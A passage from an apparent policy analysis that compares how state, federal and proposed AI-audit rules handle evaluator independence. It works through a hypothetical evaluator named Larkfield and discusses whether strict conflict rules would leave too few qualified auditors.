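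| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Company | Company may pay, but not according to results | No financial interest in either direction | Silent | All materials reasonably necessary | Company must publish, with a closed list of redactions | Silent |
| California SB 813 (criteria due by 2028) | Company, if it wants an assessment | Market rate, not tied to results | Financial relationships must not affect judgement | Silent | Silent | Silent on assessment reports | State designates and can suspend |
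| California AB 1405 (registration from 2029) | Silent | Reasonable fee | No relationship likely to impair independence; no self-review | 12 months from company to auditor; no job talks during the audit | Auditor must report gaps | Report goes to the client | State registers and can remove |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Company reports how far third parties were involved | Silent |
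| Great American AI Act (discussion draft) | Company, from licensed organisations | Federal conflict rules to follow | Federal conflict rules to follow | Federal conflict rules to follow | Unredacted materials, staff and records | Federal body publishes aggregate findings | Federal body licenses and disciplines |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
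| Anthropic's framework (proposal) | Company | Government or pooled funding | No financial interest; no major conflicts among reviewers | Silent | Unredacted risk report, best models, answers to questions | Evaluator publishes, except confidential information | Standards, perhaps licences |
| Brundage and colleagues (proposal) | Standard terms to prevent shopping for auditors | Alternatives to payment by the company | Compulsory disclosure | Cooling-off in both directions | Deep access, including staff interviews | Summary or redacted report for the public | Accreditation and an "auditor of auditors" |

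The Gujarat researchers' reform took the choice of auditor away from the company, but none of these laws does. Legislators have concentrated on share ownership and on fees that depend on results. Both are worth banning, but auditors would still fear losing future work.

### One evaluator under each text

Suppose an evaluator called Larkfield charges an AI company $1 million a year to assess its models. The company also pays Larkfield $4 million a year to train the company's hospital customers to use the models. Larkfield owns no shares in the company and needs the company's written consent to publish anything. The table shows whether each of these ties would exclude Larkfield.

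| Text | $1 million fee | $4 million of other work | Consent needed to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Only if it makes Larkfield dependent | Possibly | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | Unclear, probably not | No, but the company must publish the report |
| California SB 813 | No | Possibly | Possibly, if it gives the company control over conclusions |
| California AB 1405 | No | Probably | No |
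| New York RAISE Act | No | No | No |
| Great American AI Act | Depends on later rules | Depends on later rules | Depends on later rules |
| White House accord | No | No | No |
| Anthropic's framework | Not while a fund is lacking | Unclear | Yes |
| Brundage and colleagues | Not yet | Probably | Yes, if the company could use it to change conclusions |

AB 1405 is the only law that would probably exclude Larkfield, because a reasonable person would expect $4 million of other business to affect its objectivity. The exclusion would apply only to a covered audit, so Larkfield could still test the company's newest model for deception and call itself independent. If it were a licensed accounting firm, it might also be able to do the covered audit, since training hospital staff is not the subject of that audit.

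The result changes if Larkfield helped build the company's system for monitoring its AI agents. AB 1405 would then plainly bar it from auditing that system, however small the fee. The Illinois test is about financial interests, so it might let Larkfield review its own work unless accounting standards prevented this.

The researchers' open letter of September 2026 would exclude Larkfield more directly, because its objection to other significant business with frontier AI companies would cover the $4 million even if it came from a rival AI company. An evaluator would still have to know what counts as "significant". A fixed limit, such as 5% of the evaluator's annual revenue, would be easier to check, but it would also need a cap in dollars, because a very large firm could earn hundreds of millions of dollars from an AI company without reaching 5%.

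The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard would at least require Larkfield to answer a question about its conflicts of interest. A hospital that read the answer could give the report less weight, though it might have trouble finding another.

### Whether strict rules would leave too few evaluators

In 2025, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups opposed AB 1405. Their joint letter, which the California committee quotes, called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standards, professional rules and resources. The Frontier Model Forum also found that few organisations could do rigorous and secure assessments.

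These groups represent companies that would have to pay for audits, but the shortage is real. A rule excluding everyone who had worked at a frontier AI company would make it much worse.

However, the number of audits needed is small. METR's November assessment of the pace of research at Anthropic took roughly half a person-year. If ten companies qualified under the Illinois law, ten audits of that size would take about five person-years. But METR covered only one subject. A full audit might well take ten times as much work, so ten of them would take about 50 person-years, more than METR's whole staff could supply in a year. The current workforce therefore looks large enough for narrow audits of every large developer, but not for deep annual ones.

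Different rules would also exclude different people. A ban on other business with the assessed company would hardly affect METR, which accepts no money from AI companies. It would mainly exclude consultancies and accounting firms, which have many people trained to check internal controls but often also sell or install AI products. PwC, for example, became a reseller of OpenAI's ChatGPT in 2024. That is a good reason to keep PwC from auditing OpenAI, but not from auditing a company whose products it doesn't sell. The open letter's wording covers business with frontier AI companies in general, so it would leave fewer firms available than a rule that covers only the company under audit.

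Cooling-off periods have a greater downside because they exclude people who are hard to replace. AB 1405 excludes fewer people by applying its 12-month rule only to those who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. A former Anthropic engineer could audit OpenAI the week after she left, as well as parts of Anthropic she had not worked on.

Few organisations will have every skill an audit needs, so Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and consortia. An accounting firm could check whether a company followed its procedures, while a small group of AI specialists tested the model. Each member would have to meet the independence rules. Otherwise, the consortium could use an independent firm's name to hide another member's conflict of interest.

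Legislators can also give the field time to grow. Illinois left about 18 months between the signing of its law and the first audits, and California left more than two years before registration becomes compulsory. Companies that know they must buy audits in 2028 have a reason to pay for trial audits in 2027, which would let new evaluators hire and train people. A delay would help much less without a later audit requirement, because there would be little reason to invest in auditors that no company had to hire.

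If there is still a shortage, the EU approach lets a company go without an outside evaluator after a failed search. It might be better to let a regulator approve a conflicted evaluator for one year, publish the reason and require a second evaluator to repeat the most important tests. Larkfield could then do the work, and readers would know about the $4 million. But a regulator facing complaints about delayed releases might approve the same exception every year, and evaluators would then have little reason to give up their consulting.
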